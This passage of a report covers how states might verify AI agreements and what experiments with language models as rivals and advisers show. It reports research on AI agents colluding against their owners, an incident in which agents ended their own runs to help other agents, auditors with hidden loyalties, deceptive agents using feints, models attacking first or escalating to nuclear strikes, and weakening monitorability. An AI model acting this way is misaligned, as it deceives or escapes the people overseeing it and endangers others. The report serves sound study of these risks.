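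The University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts more hope in separate devices such as network taps. These do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together from older, simpler components. Each could also take apart a random sample. The report combines such devices with a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard, where computers could test secret models and data without showing them to either side. A perfect version would remove the transparency–security trade-off for this kind of inspection, though the report acknowledges that no real system will be perfect.

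### How ready the methods are

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated that devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. A year later, that effort had hardly begun. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* that the world lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

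Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware firm's own pilot, which combines network taps and rerun computations on one rack of H200s. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. Both companies have a commercial interest in the field, and results from a single rack may not carry over to a data centre with 100,000 chips and a hostile owner.

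| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Estimates of time, cost or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | Available now | Needs many inspectors |
| Satellite images | Available now for large sites | Reliable above about 10 megawatts if nobody hides the site |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Available now | Less than a year, in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) |
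| Rerunning parts of a training run | Prototype | Needs separate, secure computers |
| Network taps | Prototype | Several months of focused effort, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Power sensors on chips | Experiments | Perhaps one per chip, so millions, according to Baker and colleagues |
| New security features in chips | Research | Several years before enough new chips are in use |
| Neutral data centre | Research idea | Perhaps a few years, with serious investment |

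Kokotajlo's cost estimate for Plan A, at most 1 per cent of the price of a new data centre, is plausible if checking requires only taps and sensors, but would be far too low if governments had to replace the chips.

### Efficiency and scattered training

Even a perfect chip count would become less useful as AI developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. A thousand H100s could do that in less than eleven months, in a building that satellites would probably miss.

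Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to inspect many more sites. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot indefinitely prevent a particular capability from spreading. They see it as a way to delay the spread, so that states can understand the newest systems and prepare defences before everybody has them. Limits on chip production could lengthen the delay, but they would considerably harm other users of chips.

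Developers might also spread a training run over many small data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that this will soon be possible with little loss of efficiency, and they still think that a few years of work could make the rules verifiable. Scattering the chips would hide them from satellites, but the chips would still be on a register, and taps and sensors would still work. The register would have to include small sites, which would give inspectors much more to do. States could also require chips that connect only to a fixed group of others, which would make it difficult to join small clusters into a large one.

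Spreading chips across many sites helps a state more if the chips are unregistered. The state could keep each site too small to attract attention, then connect the sites when it was ready. Baker and colleagues think that so many sites would involve more accomplices, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

### Military sites

Governments will not readily let a rival's inspectors onto a military base, but a base exempt from inspection could hold any number of chips. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspections expose less of it. They also want researchers to explore data centres in containers, which inspectors might check and monitor before the armed forces moved them to undisclosed places. The inspectors would know how many chips each container held and what rules applied to them, but not where it was.

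Another option is to exempt a limited number of chips from inspection. If each side could keep 5,000 uninspected H100s, those chips would need 19 months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Such an exemption might be tolerable in a short agreement, but not in a permanent one if AI kept getting more efficient. Inspectors would still have to show that the armed forces had no more than 5,000.

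Some rules cannot be checked by counting chips. Two states might agree that an AI-controlled missile must never choose its own target, but neither would let the other examine its missiles' software. Harack and colleagues rate such agreements as verifiable only to a very limited extent today and to a limited extent after five years of serious work. The military pledge that Bessent described in November 2026 belongs in this group.

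### Could AI help the inspectors?

An AI auditor could examine a rival's code, follow up anything suspicious and report only whether the code complied. Both sides could then erase the auditor's memory, which they could not do with a human inspector. Baker and colleagues think this kind of audit may become feasible as AI systems improve at long software tasks. It would be more flexible than a fixed list of tests, which a cheat could prepare for.

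Both governments would have to trust the AI auditor, though, and a hidden loyalty to its maker could ruin the arrangement. AI therefore makes some inspections easier to imagine but not yet easier to agree on. It is more certain to make secret projects easier to hide, because they will need fewer people who might expose them.

### Which agreements states could check

| Agreement | Checkable today? | After several years of serious work? |
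|---|---|---|
| Pool resources in a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
| Switch off large declared data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Have no hidden data centre with more than 10,000 H100s | Only if nobody tries hard to hide one | Uncertain |
| Limit training in data centres that keep working | No | Probably |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons in detail | Hardly | To a limited extent |
| Delete a model or an algorithm | No | Probably not |

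The table's ratings for shared projects, working data centres and weapons are based on a report by Harack and colleagues. They conclude that limits on working data centres could be checked after five years of effort. The table's rating is "probably", which seems safer while the best public pilot covers only one rack and nobody has found a sure way to locate hidden chips. A promise to delete a model is the hardest to check because a copy fits on a few drives.

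It is easier to check that a data centre is off than that it is doing only permitted work. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

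A shutdown would deprive more than a billion people of AI services, so governments would probably accept one only in an emergency. They might accept moderate limits in calmer times, but they cannot yet verify compliance with such limits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, calls for research and testing that both countries can trust, which could begin before the governments agree on any limit.

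Chip registration is the most urgent part of that preparation. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start of a later agreement. Until they do, each year's production adds to the number of chips that inspectors might have to find.

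## Whether AI agents can prove their intentions to each other

Counting a rival's chips shows what it could build, but governments also want to know what it intends to do. A state cannot prove its intentions, because its president can promise restraint, sign a law and invite inspectors while still planning to cheat. An AI agent might offer better proof, because its behaviour comes from code and model weights that others could read. If two agents could read each other's code and weights and see that both would cooperate, they might be able to cooperate without repeated dealings or an authority above them.

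Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld set out a research programme on such questions in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023). They argue that advanced AI agents differ from the players game theory usually studies in ways that create opportunities for cooperation and new dangers. One opportunity is that agents could read each other's code before they act.

### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how letting programs read each other could solve a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. Each player writes a program to choose its move, and each program receives the other's text before it cooperates or defects. Tennenholtz's best-known program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

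Suppose Washington and Beijing both submit this program, and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each state gets 3. If Beijing submits anything else, the texts differ, so Washington's program defects and Beijing gets at most 1. Washington is in the same position, so neither state gains by changing its program. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

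In a one-shot game, where an ordinary promise does not help, the rival state's program serves as its promise because Washington's program reads it before making a move. Washington's program can then punish defection in the same round, so cooperation is possible even between states that care nothing about the future.

The rule breaks easily, though. An extra space or a renamed variable makes the texts differ, and both programs then defect. Two governments that wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly produce different texts. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls these early constructions brittle for this reason. The governments could agree on one text in advance, but they would have to agree again after every update. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

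### Proof and simulation

Later programs check what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit it as long as its logic proves only true statements.

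Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided that they search long enough for a proof. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to create an endless regress and lead both to defect.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, explains why the two programs cooperate. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. This reasoning can be carried out within the programs' own logic, which can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

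CupodBot follows the more generous rule of cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Yet two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, because the argument from Löb's theorem now works for mutual defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other, and the logic treats the two words alike, so the programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot cannot be exploited, so it defects and gets 5 while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. A government that gave its agent CupodBot's rule would lose to a rival whose agent used DupocBot's, and its agent could not even cooperate with a copy of itself.

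Simulation is an alternative to proof. If two programs each run the other to see what it does, neither finishes, because each simulation contains another one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that avoids this. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without running another, and every program in the chain copies that move.

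The random cooperation adds little to what a defector can gain. Against this program, an opponent that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4ε on average. If ε is 0.05, the average is 1.2, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

Oesterheld also proved that the simulating program cooperates with proof-based ones. This makes cooperation much less fragile, because two governments could write quite different programs and still cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which eight kinds of program competed and the more successful kinds became more common. In their main analysis, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. The result depends on which programs are included at the start.

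### Sharing secrets on condition

States may also fail to cooperate because they have secrets. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. One proposes a division without knowing whether the other's army is strong, and the other accepts it or fights.

Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A strong defender would win 70 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent, so war is worth 0.6 to a strong defender and 0.2 to a weak one. If the proposer thinks the chance of a strong defender is below two-thirds, its best offer is 0.2, and a strong defender will fight. Both would do better if they avoided war by giving the strong defender 0.7.

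The defender could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. If it would lose 0.3 to a surprise attack there, a share of 0.7 would leave it with only 0.4, so it does better to refuse inspection and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each country hands its decisions to a device, such as a program, that can examine the other country's device before revealing anything. The defender's device reveals its secrets only to a device that is bound to offer the fair division and not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others punished it, including all the outcomes that waste nothing.

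They present this as an upper limit on cooperation, since current systems lack the necessary abilities. People lack them too. For example, a general who has learned a rival's weak point cannot be made to forget it.

### Language models that read code

Before testing whether AI models cooperate when they can read each other's programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether the models could understand such programs. The models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent of the time when the researchers scrambled almost every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but none of these strategies was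 designed to fool a reader, as a cheating state's program would be.

In a second experiment, agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each match, they could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that regularly used feints, but they did not score much higher than their opponents.

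The longer-term results were mixed. In a simulation where successful types of agent spread, both honest and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, players collected coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. Agents that only maximised their score replaced both other types in this game.

The programs also read each other's code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple rules like tit for tat, which respond to past moves. Ordinary reciprocity therefore seems to explain much of their cooperation, even though they could read each other's code.

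### From short programs to real models

The agents in these experiments revealed short programs they had written, not the model that wrote them. A large model can have a trillion weights, and nobody can yet work out from them how it will behave in every situation. Goldstein lists this as one reason humans and AI systems might misjudge each other's strength, and two states inspecting each other's agents would face the same problem.

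Missiles were easier for arms inspectors to verify than AI models are. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had the same first stage, but the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show whether a model will attack a hospital's computers.

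A proof would be stronger evidence than a measurement. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results on very small programs with about 159,000 lines of formal mathematics, produced in two months and mostly written by AI. AI may soon make much larger proofs practical. But a proof needs an exact statement to prove. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is easy to define exactly because it is one of two possible moves, but nobody has a precise definition of "leaves civilian networks alone" that applies to a model's weights.

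Letting a rival read an agent's weights would also give the rival a copy of them. The rival could then run the agent, copy its skills and search in private for inputs that defeat it. If two cyber-defence agents opened their weights to each other, each would help its opponent find ways to beat it.

A state could instead put its promise in a small program that controls what the model can do. For example, the program might block every command aimed at a listed hospital network. A rival could read and test the program without seeing the model. The promise would be narrow, because the program would not protect a hospital missing from the list. The rival would also still need evidence that every command passed through the program.

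Partial information may be enough for cooperation, but only if the players are not too cautious. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a hint about which opponent it faced, and measured transparency by how much uncertainty the hint removed. When programs required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating, no equilibrium was fully cooperative at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. These thresholds apply only to the eight programs studied, but governments that fear a decisive breakout would presumably be among the more cautious players.

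Testing an agent's behaviour is the obvious substitute for understanding its weights, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can pass every test and still behave differently on any input outside the tests. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the agent cannot distinguish them from real use. Monitoring an agent during real use could catch what tests miss, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

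### The agent's promise and the state's

Program equilibrium assumes that a player cannot change its program after the other has read it. A state could break this assumption by showing inspectors one model and using another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can make such a swap undetected, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

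Imperfect detection can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates unless it detects a swap, and it detects swaps with probability q. A state that swaps in a defecting model gets 5 if the swap goes unnoticed and 1 if it is detected, so it expects 5 − 4q. Honest cooperation gives it 3, so it gains nothing by swapping if q is at least one half. If a successful swap is worth 9, q must be at least three-quarters. These are the same thresholds that the discount factor had to meet in the repeated game, because a high chance of immediate detection deters defection in the same way as a high weight on future rounds.

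Hardware that certifies which model it is running could make it easier to detect when a state has swapped one model for another, but a certificate does not show what the hardware will run later. To prevent later swaps, the two states could use chips that run only models both have approved. But a state that found a security flaw in its agent would then have to admit the flaw to its rival and get permission to repair it. Few governments would accept that for a system that defends their networks.

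An agent can commit only itself, even if nobody can alter it. If an American agent proves to a Chinese one that it will never attack, Washington can still order a different agent or a team of human hackers to do so. To rely on the proof, Beijing would need to know that Washington had no other way to attack, which is much more than the agent can show about its own code. The commitment is more useful when the agent itself is the main danger, such as when both governments fear that their agents will escalate a clash before any official can step in.

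States could also use credible commitments to threaten each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks of letting agents bind themselves. An agent that will provably shut down a rival's power grid unless its demands are met is more frightening than a minister who makes the same threat, because the minister can back down. If both states build such agents, neither state will be able to back down from its threats.

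Agents that understand each other well might cooperate against the states that use them. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion, and it is their main reason for studying transparency. They cite reports on the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which some AI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. A government may want its agent to be readable enough for a rival's agent to trust, but not so readable that the two can work together against their instructions.

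### An inspector that forgets

A more promising use of AI is as an auditor that reports only "compliant" or "not compliant". Both sides then erase its memory.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work in general. The parties agree on a model, the question it will answer, the data it may receive and the answers it may give. In the paper's simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Each enters a number, and the model can answer only "first" or "second".

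One hypothetical approach is to put the model on its own chip. The parties could X-ray the chip to compare it with the design, place it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to clear its memory.

Cryptography can already do some of this. A Lawfare article explains that one country could run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is valid, while revealing only the result. These methods offer firmer guarantees than an AI model, but they require the question to be expressed as an exact calculation. An AI inspector could handle less precise questions, such as whether a laboratory's files contain signs of an undeclared training run.

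The same idea applies to selling inventions. An inventor has to describe an invention to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) argues that AI agents in secure hardware could evaluate the invention, then forget it if the parties make no deal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a classifier for arms control that one country builds and another runs on the data passing through its own AI systems. The classifier would send back little more than "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee with no outside connections could examine anything it flagged. Sify, a technology site, reports that Chinese scientists have built an AI system to confirm that a sealed warhead is real without revealing its design. Checking a warhead is a narrower task than checking whether a country's AI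 research complies with a treaty, so it is a more realistic first use of AI in verification.

Such an inspector would ease the transparency–security trade-off because each gain in detection would reveal less of military value. Even an imperfect inspector could be enough. In the case where Coe and Vaynman's model allowed no deal, the states needed 64 per cent detection to deter cheating but could tolerate only 51 per cent. An inspector that revealed half as much would lower the required level to 55 per cent and raise the tolerable level to 81 per cent, so a deal would become possible.

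It could also protect a state that wants to hide its weakness, as Britain did between the world wars. A report showing only that British forces were within the limits would have kept their weakness secret.

### Who has to trust the inspector

Both states would have to trust whoever made the inspector. In most past agreements, the parties inspected each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* analyses 99 arrangements for checking compliance between 1959 and 2015, and international bodies account for only 21 per cent of them. But those bodies handled nine of the thirteen challenge inspections, which a party demands when it suspects a breach. An AI inspector built by one rival would fit the common pattern, but the other would suspect it of hidden loyalties. An international body would be a more acceptable owner, if it could train a capable enough model.

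Publishing the inspector's weights would let both sides study it for hidden loyalties, although neither could be sure of finding one. It would also let a cheating state privately test ways of disguising a forbidden project. If each disguise has a 1 per cent chance of fooling the inspector, a state that can try a thousand is practically certain to find one that works. Shumailov and colleagues note that open models have this weakness. Keeping the weights secret makes such testing harder, but then the inspected state has to admit a model it cannot examine.

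Trusting the hardware is another problem. Shumailov and colleagues report that the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips do not guarantee that data in memory stays confidential or is erased afterwards, so operators have to isolate the machine and cut its power. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, says that decades of arms control talks never produced a chip design that both Americans and Russians could trust, though each side was willing to trust its own chips. The two states could therefore use both countries' chips to run the same inspection and compare the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly proposes repeating calculations on several different trusted systems, then wiping their memory.

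The questions put to the inspector need as much care as its hardware, because a series of one-word answers can reveal a lot even if each reveals little. If a mobile missile launcher is in one of 1,000 shelters, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, since each can rule out half of the remaining shelters. The states would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them. The time the inspector takes to answer could also reveal information.

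The question must also mean the same thing to both governments. Shumailov and colleagues say that an AI inspector can never offer the guarantees of cryptography, partly because human language is imprecise. If a treaty limits "large training runs" and a laboratory trains a model in several stages, the inspector has to decide whether that counts as one run. A human inspector could explain the decision, but an AI inspector that outputs only "not compliant" would settle a political dispute without giving a reason.

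Mistakes would be hard to resolve for the same reason. The accused state could not show that the verdict was wrong without revealing its secrets, and the accuser would have no evidence to show its allies. An inspector with a 2 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest state each month would have about a 70 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five years. Requiring two such inspectors to agree would cut the five-year risk to about 2 per cent if their errors were independent, but models trained on similar data often make similar errors. States should therefore respond to a negative verdict with a closer inspection before they retaliate. An article on biological weapons in the Georgetown Security Studies Review similarly recommends AI as a support tool and warns against making it "an automated arbiter" of compliance.

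### Whether agents would believe the proof

Agents that negotiate for states would have to recognise when it is safe to share a secret. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten models as agents for an inventor talking to a possible buyer. The buyer's questions stayed the same, but the evidence that the conversation was confidential varied. Another model scored how much each agent revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

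| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not secure | 0.30 |
| It is secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but a security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check than after an unsupported claim of security. After a successful check, seven models revealed more and three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell by about 70 per cent. On average, the agents responded much more to an unsupported claim than to proof of it.

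The checks in this experiment were simulated, and some of the models were already old. But the weakness would matter between rivals, because an agent has to rely on its input for information about where it is running. A hostile state could falsely tell a rival's agent that the conversation was secure, while an honest state might offer valid proof and get no more cooperation for it. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park expected confidential talks to help AI players form alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

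### Better intelligence instead of consent

If AI made spying good enough, states might be able to monitor a rival without its permission. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections were unnecessary when satellites and spies could catch 49 per cent of attempts to arm. AI could help intelligence agencies get close to that rate by searching far more images, shipping records and job advertisements than human analysts can read. Baker and colleagues suggest that statements and documents from companies that supply data centres could expose hidden ones. Rivals might also detect an undeclared AI system through its effects on a country's economy, science or armed forces.

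Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) expect states to do some monitoring of chips and electricity themselves, and recommend that an AI treaty not obstruct it. They also found that international inspectors had used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They suggest continuous monitoring of computing as the main check on AI, with site visits as a backup.

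But AI also helps cheats. It can forge consistent business records, plan a data centre's power use to resemble a paper mill's, and test each disguise against a copy of the software that analysts use. If better analysis triples the chance of noticing any one clue, but better concealment removes two-thirds of the clues, the searcher will notice the same number of clues on average.

Nobody has measured whether AI helps the searcher or the cheat more, and the answer probably differs between hardware and software. A large data centre gives off heat that forged paperwork can't hide, so AI should help the searcher more there. A change to a model's training leaves no such trace, which gives the cheat the advantage.

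A state that wanted to learn about a rival's software without the rival's consent would usually have to break into a laboratory's computers or recruit someone inside. AI may make break-ins easier, but the victim could not tell whether the intruder wanted to verify a treaty, steal the model or prepare to sabotage it. A government that found a violation this way would have to choose between revealing its source and keeping the evidence to itself. An inspector accepted by both governments would give them the same verdict at the same time, and neither would have to explain how it knew.

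## Experiments with language models as players and as state advisers

Proof of an agent's intentions helps only if the agent intends to cooperate. Researchers have begun to test whether language models have that intention by giving them the roles of rivals, national leaders or government advisers. Most of the tested models date from 2025, and all are older than the best public models of late 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

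### Attacking first

Fear of a surprise attack can start a war that neither side wants. To see how language models respond to this risk, Chupilkin ran 320 games between copies of the same model (*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, 2026). In every period, each agent chose to attack or do nothing. An agent's payoff was highest if it attacked a peaceful rival, lower if both stayed peaceful, lower still if both attacked, and lowest if it was attacked while peaceful. The prisoner's dilemma has the same order of payoffs, but here the game ended as soon as any agent attacked.

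In the basic version, two agents played without knowing how many periods there would be. In each of the other versions, Chupilkin changed one thing by adding a third agent, telling the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages.

| Games that ended in war | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
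| Gemini (Google) | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Claude Sonnet's agents kept the peace in all 20 basic games, but all 20 ended in war when the agents knew which period would be the last. Gemini's stated reasoning was backward induction, working from the tenth period back to the first. In games with a known end, three quarters of the wars began in the first period.

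The attacks in the basic game are harder to justify. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ten peaceful periods are worth 30 and a successful surprise attack is worth 5. An agent that expects its rival either to attack at once or to stay peaceful throughout should hold back if it thinks peace is more than about 4 per cent likely. Chupilkin gave the agents only the order of the payoffs, so they could not calculate this. GPT-5 justified one attack as a way to rule out the worst result, much as realists would expect a state to do.

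The war rate rose from 65 per cent with two agents to 81.3 per cent with three. Part of the increase came from having one more agent that might attack. If the agents had attacked as often as before, the rate would have risen to about 71 per cent. Most of the further rise came from Claude Sonnet, which had been peaceful with a single rival.

The content of the messages can explain very little of the fall in the war rate, because agents could read each other's messages only in the next period, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first period. The agents must have attacked less because they knew they would be able to talk, or because the prompt was different. Some did use the messages inventively. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it a round ahead, which would have removed its rival's fear of a surprise attack if the rival had believed it.

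The first attack ended the game, so the results show how models treat a stranger when a surprise attack is final. This is closer to a decisive AI breakout than to an ordinary breach of an agreement. Because no victim could retaliate, the results provide no evidence about tit for tat or institutions that support it.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did let agents retaliate, and compared repeated play with other ways to support cooperation. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. In one, two sellers can undercut each other's prices; in another, an investor has to trust a partner to share the returns; and in the last, three players can each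 contribute to a common good. They told every model to maximise its own points.

In repeated play, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another with the same partner. In the reputation versions, models changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record. One of these versions also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

A mediator plays on behalf of any player that delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, two players that delegate get 3 each. If one delegates and the other defects, each gets 1, because the mediator also defects. Delegating never earns a player less than defecting would.

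A contract transfers points between players depending on what they do. If a player that defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points, the defector ends up with 2 points instead of 5, and the cooperator with 3 instead of 0. Each player then scores more by cooperating, whatever the other does. The models themselves wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts, and voted on which to use.

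The next table shows what share of the possible joint gain the models achieved, where 0 per cent means that everyone defected and 100 per cent means that everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of the six models | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |
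| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. They began with equal shares of the six models and let each share grow or shrink over 1,000 steps according to the model's score.

A simpler population shows why this helps cooperation in repeated play. Suppose half the players use tit for tat, half always defect, and a match lasts five rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 15 each, and two defectors earn 5 each. When the two kinds meet, the defector earns 9 and the tit-for-tat player 4. Tit for tat therefore averages 9.5 and defection 7, so tit for tat spreads. Its users then meet each other more often and score even higher, until the defectors disappear. In a single round, defectors score higher against everyone, so the same process drives cooperation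 down.

If fewer than one in seven players in this example used tit for tat at the start, however, the defectors would take over. Two rival governments also could not count on having 1,000 rounds to adjust before one of them suffered a serious loss.

Surprisingly, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, and information about earlier partners reduced cooperation further. An institution that published each state's conduct would do little to encourage cooperation among agents like these.

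Repeated play worked about equally well whether the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90 per cent. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that the researchers used, cooperation is possible whenever that chance is at least 50 per cent, so all three values were high enough. The similar results therefore do not show that the models ignore the prospect of future rounds.

Mediators and contracts worked best, but states could not use them in this form because no higher authority would enforce them. The experimenters made the mediator's moves and transferred the points, so no player could break a contract. If China owed the United States a payment for exceeding a limit on AI training, nobody could make it pay. For small stakes, the two countries could deposit money in a neutral country beforehand, but no deposit would be large enough to outweigh a decisive lead in AI. The 59 per cent result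 for repeated play is a better guide to relations between states, because only the players' own retaliation sustained cooperation.

### Sanctions and the problem of who enforces them

Agents with different owners may have to live under rules that one of those owners enforces. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied this in a simulated town whose inhabitants all ran on Grok, a model from the American company xAI. The agents could work, talk, vote, steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. The researchers chose Grok because its agents had been the most violent in an earlier, similar simulation.

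Punishment had no visible effect on the punished agents. In one of the four studies, a single agent committed at least 86 per cent of the crimes in every run and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also took revenge on agents that had reported them.

Better evidence helped somewhat. Victims proved 92 per cent of their reports when they could use a signed record of every action, compared with 42 per cent when they relied on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. But the record made no difference when nobody used it to punish or block crimes.

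Prevention worked much better than punishment. When the software checked each action and refused the forbidden ones, it stopped all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs.

In the study that comes closest to relations between states, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the server that enforced the rules. While that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, its server let through 71 crimes by its own agents. The server upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of the organisation's false accusations against innocent agents. The victims kept filing reports and never proposed expelling the cheats. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false verdicts in ten runs.

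A rival state that controlled an inspection system could abuse it in the same way, which is a good reason to give both sides the means to check its findings. Preventing violations is harder between states than in the town, where the software can cancel a theft because it happens inside the software. A shared record cannot stop a cyberattack on somebody else's computers.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the finding that sanctions failed. The main offender's instructions had pushed it towards crime, and it may have had little reason to value what the sanctions took away, whereas governments do value trade and access to chips. All the agents ran on one family of models, and none could attack the record itself. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped to design the system they tested, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

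### Threats, deception and deadlines in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the Cold War superpowers. As in a real crisis, the models could bluff and choose from many degrees of force. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

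In every turn, both leaders assessed the crisis and predicted the rival's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their thirty options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from announcements that nuclear weapons were under consideration to actual strikes.

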